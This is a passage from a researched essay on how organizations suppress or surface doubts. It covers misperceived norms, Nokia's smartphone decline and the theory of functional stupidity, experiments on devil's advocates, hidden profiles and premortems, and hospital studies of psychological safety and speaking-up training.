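In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company let about 300 women choose between a day's work making calls from home and a better-paid day interviewing people in shopping malls. It told a randomly chosen group of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up for it from 15% to about 26%.

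These are large effects for one piece of information. But the men were deciding within their own households, and most already favoured the option that the correction made easier. A director who learns that six colleagues share a doubt still has to challenge a chief executive in front of them. Simply Psychology describes a study by De Souza and Schmader (2022) that is a little closer to the director's situation. Men who learned how widely other men supported gender equality became more willing to act as allies to women.

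The Saudi researchers also asked men how often they discussed women's work with male friends and relatives. Men who often discussed it misjudged other men's opinions only slightly, while those who rarely did misjudged them badly. This again suggests that conversation helps, although people with a better sense of others' opinions may also find the subject easier to bring up.

### Replications and pooled results

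The Saudi misperception seems to be real. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same questions to male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh and largely reproduced the underestimation. The pattern was markedly different when students were asked how a mother's job affects her family. People may therefore know that others accept a general principle but misjudge what those others think of its consequences, or the reverse. A survey about a product launch would have to ask about the launch decision itself, because nearly everyone will agree that safety matters.

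Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people. They looked for any field study of such beliefs, whether or not it was about misperceptions, so their sample is less one-sided than the one in Sedlar and colleagues' review of normalized deviance. For four-fifths of the main beliefs they analysed, at least half the respondents were not close to the truth. People were more accurate about members of their own group than about outsiders, so a company's staff may misjudge each other less than these figures suggest.

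Bursztyn and Yang found that corrections generally changed what people believed about others. They changed behaviour less reliably, and large changes often appeared only in studies that measured behaviour straight after the correction. That would be a serious weakness in a campaign against drinking, which has to work for years, but it matters less for a single vote if the organizers reveal the survey results just before it.

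### Trials inside two banks

Corrections of this kind have also been tested in workplaces. Davidson, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting men to take longer parental leave and work flexibly*, ran randomized trials at Santander UK and at a second large bank that chose to remain anonymous. They first surveyed male employees, who underestimated their colleagues' support for long parental leave. At Santander, men would on average encourage a colleague to take eight weeks but thought others would encourage only six. At the second bank the figures were 12 and eight, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the trials.

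Some of the men were then told that most of their male colleagues supported longer leave, and the rest were not told. The correction increased the number who intended to take between five and eight weeks, by 62% at Santander and by 50% at the second bank. But at Santander it also reduced the number who planned to take more than 16 weeks. The average length of intended leave did not rise at either bank. Santander's trial also covered flexible working, and men who received the correction said they were 4% more likely to work flexibly.

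Davidson and colleagues suspect the wording of the message at Santander was partly to blame. It mentioned support for five or more weeks of leave, and men who had wanted much longer may have taken five weeks as the norm. For the second bank, they rewrote the message to mention different lengths of leave, which helped somewhat.

Both trials measured men's intentions, not the leave they took, and asking for parental leave is very different from opposing a company's strategy. The trials still reveal a risk in telling a group what its members think. Suppose most people at a review meeting would accept a two-week delay, but a few want six months because they have seen something alarming. If the chair announces only that most people support two weeks, those few may lower their request to match. The chair should show everyone the full range of answers and the reasons people gave for the longest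 delays.

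## Nokia's smartphones and the theory of functional stupidity

The directors Westphal and Bednar studied had doubts but hid them. Alvesson and Spicer wanted to explain how intelligent people at work come to have so few doubts, and why a company might prefer that. Journalists and managers quickly took up their theory of functional stupidity, but researchers have hardly tested it. Nokia is a good case to test it on because the company made half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and sold its phone business six years later, and two researchers have interviewed many of the people involved.

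### How people stop asking

In their 2012 paper, Alvesson and Spicer describe how the three failures in their definition appear in the workplace. People don't question beliefs and rules that have come to seem natural or inevitable. A company where nobody asks for reasons may adopt a new practice only because others have or because it looks good. An accountant who never thinks beyond the immediate task may turn a complicated question into numbers without asking what the numbers represent.

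Alvesson and Spicer blame functional stupidity on what they call an "economy of persuasion". In rich countries, they argue, there is little spontaneous demand for much of what companies produce, so companies work hard to create it through branding, marketing and public relations. Companies also aim some of this persuasion at their own staff, with mission statements, grand job titles and programmes to build a corporate culture. Employees who believe in the company's image find it easier to persuade everyone else, so even justified doubt is bad for business.

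*The Stupidity Paradox* (Alvesson and Spicer, 2016) gives the example of CCC, an IT consultancy with about 500 staff. CCC prided itself on combining IT with expertise in management and strategy, although nearly all its employees were programmers and systems analysts. A former senior manager called the idea "a myth, a sales trick". The idea worked well while the market was growing, because staff were proud of the firm and clients were impressed. But some subsidiaries took it seriously and hired expensive strategy experts, who were overqualified for the work that customers wanted. When a recession came, people who were used to thinking positively were slow to respond.

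CCC also had a rule that nobody should criticize without making a constructive suggestion. Alvesson and Spicer think this rule discouraged doubt in four ways. It told people to be quiet, kept problems off the agenda until someone had a solution, promoted a belief in being positive, and defined what a good employee was like. The director of one advertising agency was blunter, telling copywriters never to visit the factories that made the products because knowing the truth would make the adverts harder to write.

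Employees then begin to censor their own thinking. According to Alvesson and Spicer, people usually need someone else to confirm a doubt before they take it seriously, and they tend to drop it if nobody will discuss it. Consultants at one large firm praised its promotion system as fair and treated the arbitrary decisions they had experienced as exceptions.

Asking few questions can help for a while, since employees get promoted and the company saves the time it would have spent justifying itself. These benefits encourage people to ask even fewer, until the gap between what they believe and what is happening becomes too large to ignore.

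### What Nokia's managers knew and what they reported

Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, studied Nokia's decline between 2005 and 2010. They conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, mostly after the company had given up on its own smartphone software. To limit the effects of hindsight, they separately asked people at different levels about the same events, seeking specific incidents rather than general impressions. They also checked the accounts against published sources and some confidential documents.

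About a year before the iPhone's launch, Nokia had good specifications for it, and an internal market review warned that the company had no touch screens. The chief executive passed the warning on with an instruction to act, and kept raising the subject with the other executives.

Software was the bigger problem. Nokia's operating system, Symbian, was old and difficult to modify, and its planned replacement, MeeGo, was years away. Middle managers knew they could not deliver what top managers wanted in the time allowed, but many said they could. One remembered an "insanely optimistic deadline" for a critical part of a product. He thought of saying so, felt his heart race, and kept quiet. Another described a supervisor who had staff move the points on a chart to make progress look better. Some units that expected to be late said nothing, hoping another unit would have to admit a delay first.

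These managers were mostly afraid of people inside Nokia. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting, and another executive once pounded a table so hard that fruit went flying. One software manager who resisted impossible requests lost responsibilities, while someone else always promised to meet such requests. Managers also avoided criticizing other units in front of the chief executive, because those units would retaliate at the first opportunity.

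Top managers therefore kept hearing that the next phone was a month or two away, even when it would be one or two years late. One of them said this was why nobody started improvements that would take six months. A six-month improvement is easy to justify if the phone is 18 months away, but not if everyone thinks it is due in two months.

The top managers had little software expertise, so they could not tell for themselves how much work an early prototype still needed. They kept favouring new phones over the operating system that all the phones depended on. When the N97, Nokia's answer to the iPhone, came out in 2009 and barely worked, at least one top manager was surprised. A new chief executive turned to Microsoft for software in 2011, and Microsoft eventually bought the phone business.

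### Fear, silence or functional stupidity?

In *The Stupidity Paradox*, Alvesson and Spicer use Nokia as an example of a "culture of optimism" that encouraged functional stupidity. They say little about fear, which is central to Vuori and Huy's explanation. Alvesson and Spicer also attribute the remark "If you were too negative, it would be your head on the block" to a middle manager, but in Vuori and Huy's paper a top manager said it. So at least one top manager understood, even if only afterwards, why bad news did not reach the top.

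The false schedules are a clear case of organizational silence. The middle managers were still thinking, and some of them openly discussed with each other whether to tell their bosses, so this was not pluralistic ignorance. Training them to question assumptions would not have helped. They needed to be able to report a delay without risking their jobs, and top managers needed someone who could test the phones and had no stake in the schedule.

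Other parts of the story fit functional stupidity better. Middle managers who asked critical questions about strategy were typically refused reasons and told, "Don't challenge me, but focus on implementation". Several managers sincerely thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, a faster type of mobile connection. Some compared rivals' existing phones with the ones Nokia was planning, which favored Nokia. The same person could therefore keep quiet about one issue and be complacent about another.

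Top managers censored their own thinking too. One admitted that they had believed in Nokia's software partly because the alternative, buying it from outside and making only the hardware, was "horrible". The assumption that Nokia needed its own operating system was probably the one that most deserved a challenge. But questioning it would not have guaranteed a good answer. Samsung adopted Google's Android software and prospered, while Nokia's deal with Microsoft ended with the sale of its phone business.

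Alvesson and Spicer say that anxiety and insecurity can reinforce functional stupidity, and they count threats among the ways managers discourage doubt. But if the term includes people who know what is wrong and are too frightened to say so, it just means silence. It is more useful for describing people who no longer ask whether something is wrong.

Nokia's case also makes it harder to explain a risky decision by competition alone, without any failure to think. Its top managers had good reason to worry about Apple and Google, and their constant worry led them to demand faster work. Under that pressure, middle managers hid delays. A company can therefore think carefully about its rivals and still decide badly, because competitive pressure has made its information about its own product unreliable.

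Self-interest may have biased this account, since by the time of the interviews, middle managers had a reason to blame their bosses and top managers had a reason to say they had been misled. Still, many interviewees admitted things that made them look bad, and some documents mentioning fear date from before the collapse, including a 2007 news article about frightened employees joining unions. Vuori and Huy also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former Nokia managers and particularly invited disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main points, which is encouraging, but almost nine in ten did not reply.

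It is harder to show that Nokia lost the market because of fear. Vuori and Huy studied one company and do not claim that fear was the only cause. They point out that Steve Jobs also frightened people at Apple, and suggest that he knew the technology too well for his staff to mislead him. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on a biography and press reports rather than interviews at Apple. If it is right, fear does the most damage when bosses can't check their staff's work.

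Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, examined Nokia's later move from phones to network equipment. According to Aalto University, they drew on 120 interviews and found that the board had helped by setting new norms for its discussions with top managers and by having many options generated instead of one. This addressed both problems by making conversation safer and stopping a single strategy from looking inevitable. But without a comparison company, we can't tell how much the board's approach contributed to the recovery.

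### Could the theory be wrong?

Functional stupidity, the best-known concept in this part of the field, has surprisingly little research behind it. In *Functional stupidity*, a critique in the journal *ephemera*, Butler complains that Alvesson and Spicer offer no empirical evidence and rely on phrases such as "in some cases". This is a little harsh, because their paper cites many case studies, including Alvesson's own work on the IT consultancy. But those studies did not test the theory, and Alvesson and Spicer could choose examples that suited it.

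Butler's other objections are harder to answer. Alvesson and Spicer never say how much functional stupidity is too much, or how a manager could tell. They also change what they mean by "functional". At first the lack of thought itself brings the benefits, but later "functional" and "stupid" are separate ingredients that a manager has to balance. And many of the benefits go to senior managers. When staff never ask about a company's use of cheap overseas labour, the company avoids an expensive argument, but the labourers don't benefit. Lomellini, in *How Much Stupidity Do Organisations Need?*, also finds the concept ambiguous and thinks it lacks a coherent account of causes.

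Butler also worries that the idea has become a management buzzword. Fortune reported that Alvesson and Spicer had found that stupidity boosted productivity, but they had not measured productivity.

Their later book, *The Stupidity Paradox*, answers only part of this. Alvesson and Spicer say that organizations more often have too much functional stupidity than too little. They concede that the mix of good and bad in a company's culture is hard to assess precisely. They add that cultures tend to slip from functional to stupid "sooner or later", but because they give no time frame, almost no evidence could count against that claim.

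The theory as a whole has the same weakness, because anyone who already knows how the story ended can make it fit. If a company whose staff ask few questions does well, its stupidity can be called functional, and if it fails, it can be said to have had too much. The theory can also explain why staff start asking questions (reality had become impossible to ignore) or why they don't (the stupidity was reinforcing itself). In addition, people rarely apply the word "stupidity" to a gamble that paid off.

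In *Slipping into functional stupidity*, Paulsen tried to make the idea more precise by observing work at the Swedish Public Employment Service. Paulsen concluded that functional stupidity is a temporary state, not a personality trait. Employees slip into complying without thinking, and can think about it afterwards. Improbable Research's *‘Functional Stupidity’* (2016) lists the ten reasons Paulsen found why employees slip, called "stupidity rationales", which include defeatism, work ethic and fun.

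That allowed Fagerberg, McKee and Paulsen (2020), in *The unreflective practitioner*, to survey 120 social workers in six Swedish municipalities using 20 statements that covered the ten rationales. Most of the statements worked well as measures, and the answers supported most elements of the model. Workers who gave cynical reasons for complying tended to be less satisfied with their jobs, while those who gave fun as a reason tended to be more satisfied. Fagerberg and colleagues describe this as the first quantitative test of the concept.

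The test was small, and it examined the reasons people give for going along with tasks they find morally or professionally problematic, not whether their employers made worse decisions as a result. A questionnaire may also miss the people who are most affected, because anyone who can explain why they stopped thinking about a problem has evidently begun to reflect on it again.

Some narrower claims could be proved wrong, however. If a ban on criticism without solutions hides problems, teams that drop the ban should report more unsolved problems than teams that keep it. A company could test this by choosing at random which teams drop the ban. Researchers could also collect the written reasons for a few hundred decisions and have people score the reasons without knowing how the decisions turned out. If the decisions with poor reasons turned out as well as the rest, functional stupidity would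 be of little use as a warning.

Until someone runs such tests, managers should treat the book's practical advice with caution. According to InfoQ's review, the book recommends devil's advocates, premortems and "bullshit bans". These may be good ideas, but none comes from a test of the theory, so each needs its own evidence.

### Signs that someone could check

The theory is more useful as a guide to where to look. An outsider could check whether anyone wrote down a reason and a rejected alternative for each of a company's last ten major decisions. "Our competitors are doing it" may be a good reason, but the record should include why it matters in this case. A missing reason might only mean poor record-keeping, so the next step is to ask two of the people involved, separately, why the company made the decision. If neither can say, or if they are told that questioning the goal is not their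 job, the problem goes beyond record-keeping.

The outsider can also easily detect whether an organization demands solutions only. They can check whether staff may report problems they don't know how to fix, how many such problems are on the current list, and what happened to the last few people who raised one. It is suspicious if a complicated project lists no such problems.

The Nokia case also suggests checking for silence by comparing all past forecasts for the same product. If they have put completion two months away for a year, people are either hiding delays or estimating very badly. The reviewer can then check which team won the resources when estimates differed and whether it delivered on time, because at Nokia a promise was often enough to win them.

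## Experiments with devil's advocates, real dissenters and premortems

Alvesson and Spicer recommend devil's advocates and premortems but tested neither. Much of the demand for such remedies goes back to the psychologist Irving Janis, who argued in the 1970s that close-knit groups of advisers had made disastrous decisions, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, because they valued agreement too highly. Janis called this **groupthink**, and the idea became famous on rather weak evidence. According to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), researchers mostly measured dissent by asking people afterwards how much there had been. People who believe that good decisions need dissent may remember more of it in the decisions that went well. The evidence is better for Janis's claim that groups decide badly when they shut out outside information.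 Klocke (2007) cites an analysis of historical cases that found that top management teams made better decisions when they were more open to such information. Janis's emphasis on close-knit groups looks more doubtful, since Westphal and Bednar found that directors misread each other most on boards with few friendships.

### A critic by appointment

A group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against its plan. It can also use a more elaborate technique, dialectical inquiry, in which people draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions and debate the two plans.

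Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques also improved groups' performance compared with relying on unchallenged expert advice.

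Although devil's advocates did better than unchallenged advice, they may still help less than a colleague who really disagrees. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that these techniques give a meeting more structure, which could be what helps. A chair who told everyone to spend 20 minutes listing a plan's faults might get the same benefit without appointing a devil's advocate. By the same reasoning, a devil's advocate who makes one token objection just before the vote may achieve nothing.

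### When the critic means it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that people respond differently to a critic who is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. They read arguments that they thought came from three other people, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, the arguments were always the same, but some participants thought B believed them and others thought the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

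The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the two kinds of critic again. It reports that the devil's advocate in the earlier work seemed mainly to prompt thoughts that supported the view people already held.

In that earlier work, participants had not known what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have explained the result. Nemeth and colleagues therefore tried three versions, in which participants either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate agreed with it. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions that participants came up with, and an authentic dissenter led to better results than any of the three versions.

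Chairs who know that an engineer has doubts often invite that engineer to be the devil's advocate, thinking that the role will make it safer to speak. It may, but it also gives colleagues who might have taken the doubts seriously a reason to treat them as a performance, even if they know the engineer is sincere.

An assigned critic can harden the majority's view, perhaps because the critic is only pretending to disagree. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggested that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, whereas you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent will keep raising objections and might be right, while an assigned critic stops when the exercise is over. By then the group has practised its replies and thought of new reasons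 for the plan, and its members may feel that they have heard the other side.

The difference also appears among employees and managers, not just students. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. The participants were 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations, in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, and in others one member preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement prevented one-sided searching better than a devil's advocate did, and the members' confidence seemed to explain much of the difference. The experiment examined what information groups looked for, so this result does not show that they made better decisions.

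A devil's advocate can still help when nobody in the room disagrees, since Schwenk's results suggest that an assigned critic is better than none. But the chair should first find out privately whether anyone has real doubts, and let that person speak for themselves. If no one does, the assigned critic would probably do more good by looking for facts than by arguing, because a missing test is a real gap even if the person who points it out is playing a role.

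### Facts that only one person knows

Groups also go wrong when each member knows something that the others don't. Suppose three managers are choosing between two suppliers. They all know three good things about supplier A and one good thing about supplier B. Each also knows another good thing about B that the other two don't. So each manager arrives at the meeting with three points for A and two for B, and prefers A. Together, though, they know four good things about B. Psychologists call this a **hidden profile**, because the better option stays hidden until people pool what they know.

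Something similar may have happened on the call before Challenger's launch, when some people with useful information kept quiet.

Garold Stasser and William Titus tested the effect in 1985. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when members had to pool it. Later researchers have replicated the result several times. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a pooled analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, which found that groups spend most of their time discussing information that everyone already has.

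Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups find the right option. However, 12% of groups whose members had been steered towards two different wrong options found it, compared with 24% of groups whose members had been steered towards the same wrong option. The steering had not worked well, though, so some groups that were supposed to disagree may not have disagreed.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran another experiment with 447 students, in which groups of three had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But every student's information sheet listed only three of C's good points and all three bad ones, while it listed all four good points and only two of the bad ones for each of the others. The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes,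 handed them in and named their favourite. This time, the researchers used these preferences to form groups that agreed or disagreed, so the dissenters really held the views they argued for.

Technical problems with the videotapes ruled out 14 of the 149 groups. The rest did as follows:

| How the group started | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
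| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |

A dissenter who was right helped a great deal. Dissenters who were wrong seem to have helped too, although the difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

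The videotapes suggest that mistaken dissenters helped by keeping the discussion going until people got to candidate C, whom nobody had wanted. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of their information, while groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed picked its candidate without mentioning a single fact. Once the researchers accounted for how much a group had said about C, disagreement by itself no longer predicted success.

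Many groups with dissenters still chose badly, including nearly three-quarters of those whose dissenters were all mistaken and more than a third of those in which someone had preferred C from the start. The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers could not control how many students would prefer C.

The 19 groups with complete information served only as a check that the task worked, but their result is the most practical one in the table. If people write down what they know and circulate it before a meeting, they may not need a dissenter to bring it out. This is much harder outside a laboratory, because the students had 40 facts of roughly equal importance, while people on a real project have thousands and can't easily tell which ones their colleagues lack.

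### Premortems and the 30% claim

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader explains the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. The manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

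Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the figure does not measure accuracy. Klein cited the study when he wrote that people who picture an event as already past become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but according to Collins, in *The premortem*, the study had not measured that.

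Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin. Their best-supported effect is to make people less confident in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, which is worrying unless the solutions were good.

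In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a plan for responding to a university security breach. Doing a premortem reduced their confidence more than imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. Among another 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no detectable difference, but an experiment this small could easily have missed one. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with.

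The best evidence that premortems find real dangers comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or brainstorming. The plan came from a real project, so a panel of senior academics could check which teams had predicted the unexpected problems that later occurred. The panel also scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams did better on both counts and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The experiment comes closer to measuring accuracy than counting reasons does, but it had only about 20 teams, and all of them worked on the same plan.

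It is less clear that premortems change what people do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a pilot and three larger studies with 2,345 people in all. Participants made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Participants worked alone on their own goals, so a team reviewing a shared plan might behave differently.

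A team can check for this problem by counting how many reasons on its list it could do something about. But it may not act even on those. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that did premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team came up with about 18 reasons why its game might fail and 17 ways to prevent them. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, with too many levels, for example, yet few teams simplified their games. The study had no comparison group, so the premortems may still have helped a little.

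In an experiment with 52 Army cadets, teams carried out six timed field exercises, half using a premortem and half using the usual military method of checking a plan. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan. However, the cadets carried out their plans immediately and had not already put months of work into them.

Organizations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Energy Department sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that the technique had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. The review is useful evidence that busy engineers will keep doing premortems for years, but weaker evidence that the projects went better, because the reviewers were assessing their own industry's practice and did not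 run a controlled trial.

### Students without careers at stake

The students choosing a pilot spent about 100 minutes in the laboratory and received €9 each, plus a chance of a CD voucher if their group chose correctly. These techniques could be more or less effective in a company's review meeting, where conditions are different.

The findings about how people use information probably carry over best to organizations, because a career doesn't make people better at guessing which facts their colleagues lack. Employees and managers responded to real disagreement in the 2002 experiment, and experienced engineers identified risks better with a premortem. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared devil's advocacy with other methods among fast-advancing middle managers.

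The effects are unlikely to be the same size in real committees. The students knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each student held some unique information, which is more than most committees know. Jarrett notes that groups perform better on problems with a correct answer than when they have to reach a shared opinion, and many decisions about risk are partly matters of opinion. An expert who has publicly defended a plan for two years also has more to lose by changing sides than a student who learned about the candidates half an hour ago.

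Willingness to dissent carries over least from experiments to organizations. The pilot experiment measured how much disagreement helps when people lose nothing by disagreeing. At Nokia, managers who knew the schedule was impossible told their bosses it was possible. An organization like that already has authentic dissenters and needs to hear from them, which is why hospitals and airlines train staff to speak up. A premortem may help a little here because everybody has to criticize the plan, so nobody stands out. But if people fear that the boss will remember who said what, they can easily list only harmless reasons the plan might fail.

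Taking account of how many studies there are, what the researchers measured and who took part, I would rank the techniques' evidence like this:

1. Sharing everyone's information before the discussion. Several teams have replicated the large difference this makes to the number of correct decisions, though always on tasks designed so that the full information would reveal the answer.
2. Authentic dissent. It led to more correct decisions among students and a fairer search for information among managers. How well it works when dissent could cost someone a promotion is unknown.
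3. Devil's advocacy. Schwenk's pooled analysis gives it broader support than authentic dissent has, but only against having no critic. It did worse when researchers compared it directly with a real dissenter, and it may strengthen the view it was supposed to test.
4. Premortems. They reliably lower confidence, and in one small experiment professionals used them to find better risks. The evidence that they change decisions is mixed, so a team that holds one should record what it changed in the plan as a result.

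## Hospitals, cockpits and nuclear regulators: getting concerns reported

Hospitals, airlines and nuclear regulators have spent decades trying to get frightened or busy staff to raise concerns. One of the most useful findings came from a study whose results looked wrong at first.

### More errors in the better units

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a Harvard team that was counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected well-led nursing units to make fewer errors (*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson 1996). Investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and the units that rated their nurse managers highest tended to have the most errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 0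 means no relationship and 1 means both measures rank the units in the same order.

Sicker patients did not explain the result. Edmondson suspected that the good units were hiding less. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error counts, with one exception. The number of errors that investigators knew about only because someone volunteered them correlated strongly with good coaching by the nurse manager (0.79). The correlation was much weaker for errors that also showed up in the charts (0.31). A nurse in one of the stricter units told the researchers, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

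Edmondson studied only eight units and could not separate the errors people made from the errors they let others find. So the study doesn't show whether the open units were safer, but it shows why a manager can't judge safety by the number of reports. Suppose one team makes 40 mistakes a year and reports half of them, while another makes 80 and reports a tenth. Their managers see 20 and 8 reports, so the more dangerous team looks safer. If that team becomes less afraid to report, its reports may rise even as it makes fewer mistakes.

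Hospital staff can leave nearly all errors unreported. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors in a State Psychiatric Hospital* cites a study at another hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported.

A rise in reports is therefore often a good sign and a fall is often a bad one, but not always. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 318 hospital employees in which groups with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, perhaps because they had learned from earlier ones. It also describes a training programme for heart surgery teams after which errors seemed to fall but reporting did not rise. The researchers guessed that staff had started resolving minor errors among themselves.

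An organization can tell these cases apart with a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. An AI developer could list the problems that outside testers and users found after each release, then ask whether anyone inside had already known about them. Things are probably improving if staff are raising more concerns and outsiders are finding fewer surprises, but probably not if staff have gone quiet and outsiders are still finding them.

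### Does psychological safety prevent harm?

Researchers usually measure psychological safety by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "If you make a mistake in this unit it is held against you". An analysis published in 2017 pooled 136 samples of workers and students. Teams that felt safer shared more information (a correlation of 0.50) and did more to learn from their work (0.52). Individuals who felt safer also spoke up more, but that correlation was only 0.31, so psychological safety accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how much people spoke up.

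Most of this evidence is correlational, and much of it comes from asking the same person about both psychological safety and its supposed effects. Only 13% of the correlations used different sources for the two. Someone in a good mood may rate their team as both safe and effective. The correlation between psychological safety and individual performance was 0.40 for subjective ratings of performance and 0.07 for objective measures. It was also much higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), which suggests that studies with weaker results were less likely to be published. Cause may also run the other way, because a person who raises a concern and gets a good response will probably feel safer afterwards.

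There is even less evidence on actual harm. Montgomery and colleagues found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective measures of patient safety. Five found a significant relationship, but the results were mixed. In one, psychiatric units with less psychological safety physically restrained patients more often, while units with more of it put patients in seclusion more often. Another study found no significant link with hospital infections. Montgomery and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet say how psychological safety and patient safety are related.

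In one of the nine studies, staff in a cancer radiotherapy department read five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, some closer to disaster than others. Psychological safety made more difference to whether staff would report an event when the event had nearly caused harm. It may therefore do less to encourage reporting of odd early results that nobody finds alarming, like those NASA's engineers came to accept.

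### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have tried to change behaviour directly by training staff to raise concerns. A typical course teaches a sequence of phrases, such as "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue". Trainees practise them in a simulated emergency where a senior colleague is about to make a mistake.

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) found 14 attempts to help healthcare staff speak up, with mixed results. In a randomized trial, teams trained in teamwork skills asked more questions and were more assertive during a simulated newborn resuscitation than teams without that training. But another randomized trial, with anaesthesiologists, found no significant improvement, and only 25% of them challenged a fellow anaesthesiologist.

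Changing what people think about speaking up doesn't reliably change what they do. In one of the 14 studies, junior doctors watched videos of senior doctors describing how they had struggled to speak up as interns. Afterwards the juniors felt better about challenging seniors, but they did no better in a practical test. By contrast, *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up in cases of medical errors* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) reviewed 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence. A company that evaluates a course with a feedback form could therefore overestimate or underestimate its effect on behaviour.

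Few of the studies measured what happened to patients. After one course, 78% of participants thought they were better able to question people in authority, and the hospital recorded far fewer near misses and serious events that needed investigation. O'Donovan and McAuliffe treat the recorded events as an objective measure, but Edmondson's result is a reason for caution, because staff may have reported fewer of them.

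Two trials with trainee respiratory therapists show that a good result can be fragile. In *Integrating Virtual Simulation with Course Curriculum to Improve Patient Advocacy through Speaking Up*, 34 students had to challenge a senior anaesthesiologist's mistake in a simulation a month after their lessons. Those who had also played a training game spoke up more often. Violato, Stefura and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Institution Longitudinal Randomised Control Trial of Speaking Up*, then ran a larger trial with 60 students at two schools. The schools' results differed so much that the researchers went back to one of them to ask instructors why so many of its students had spoken up. Students there also challenged the mistake about 19 seconds sooner on average than those at the other school, so where students trained may have mattered more than the game.

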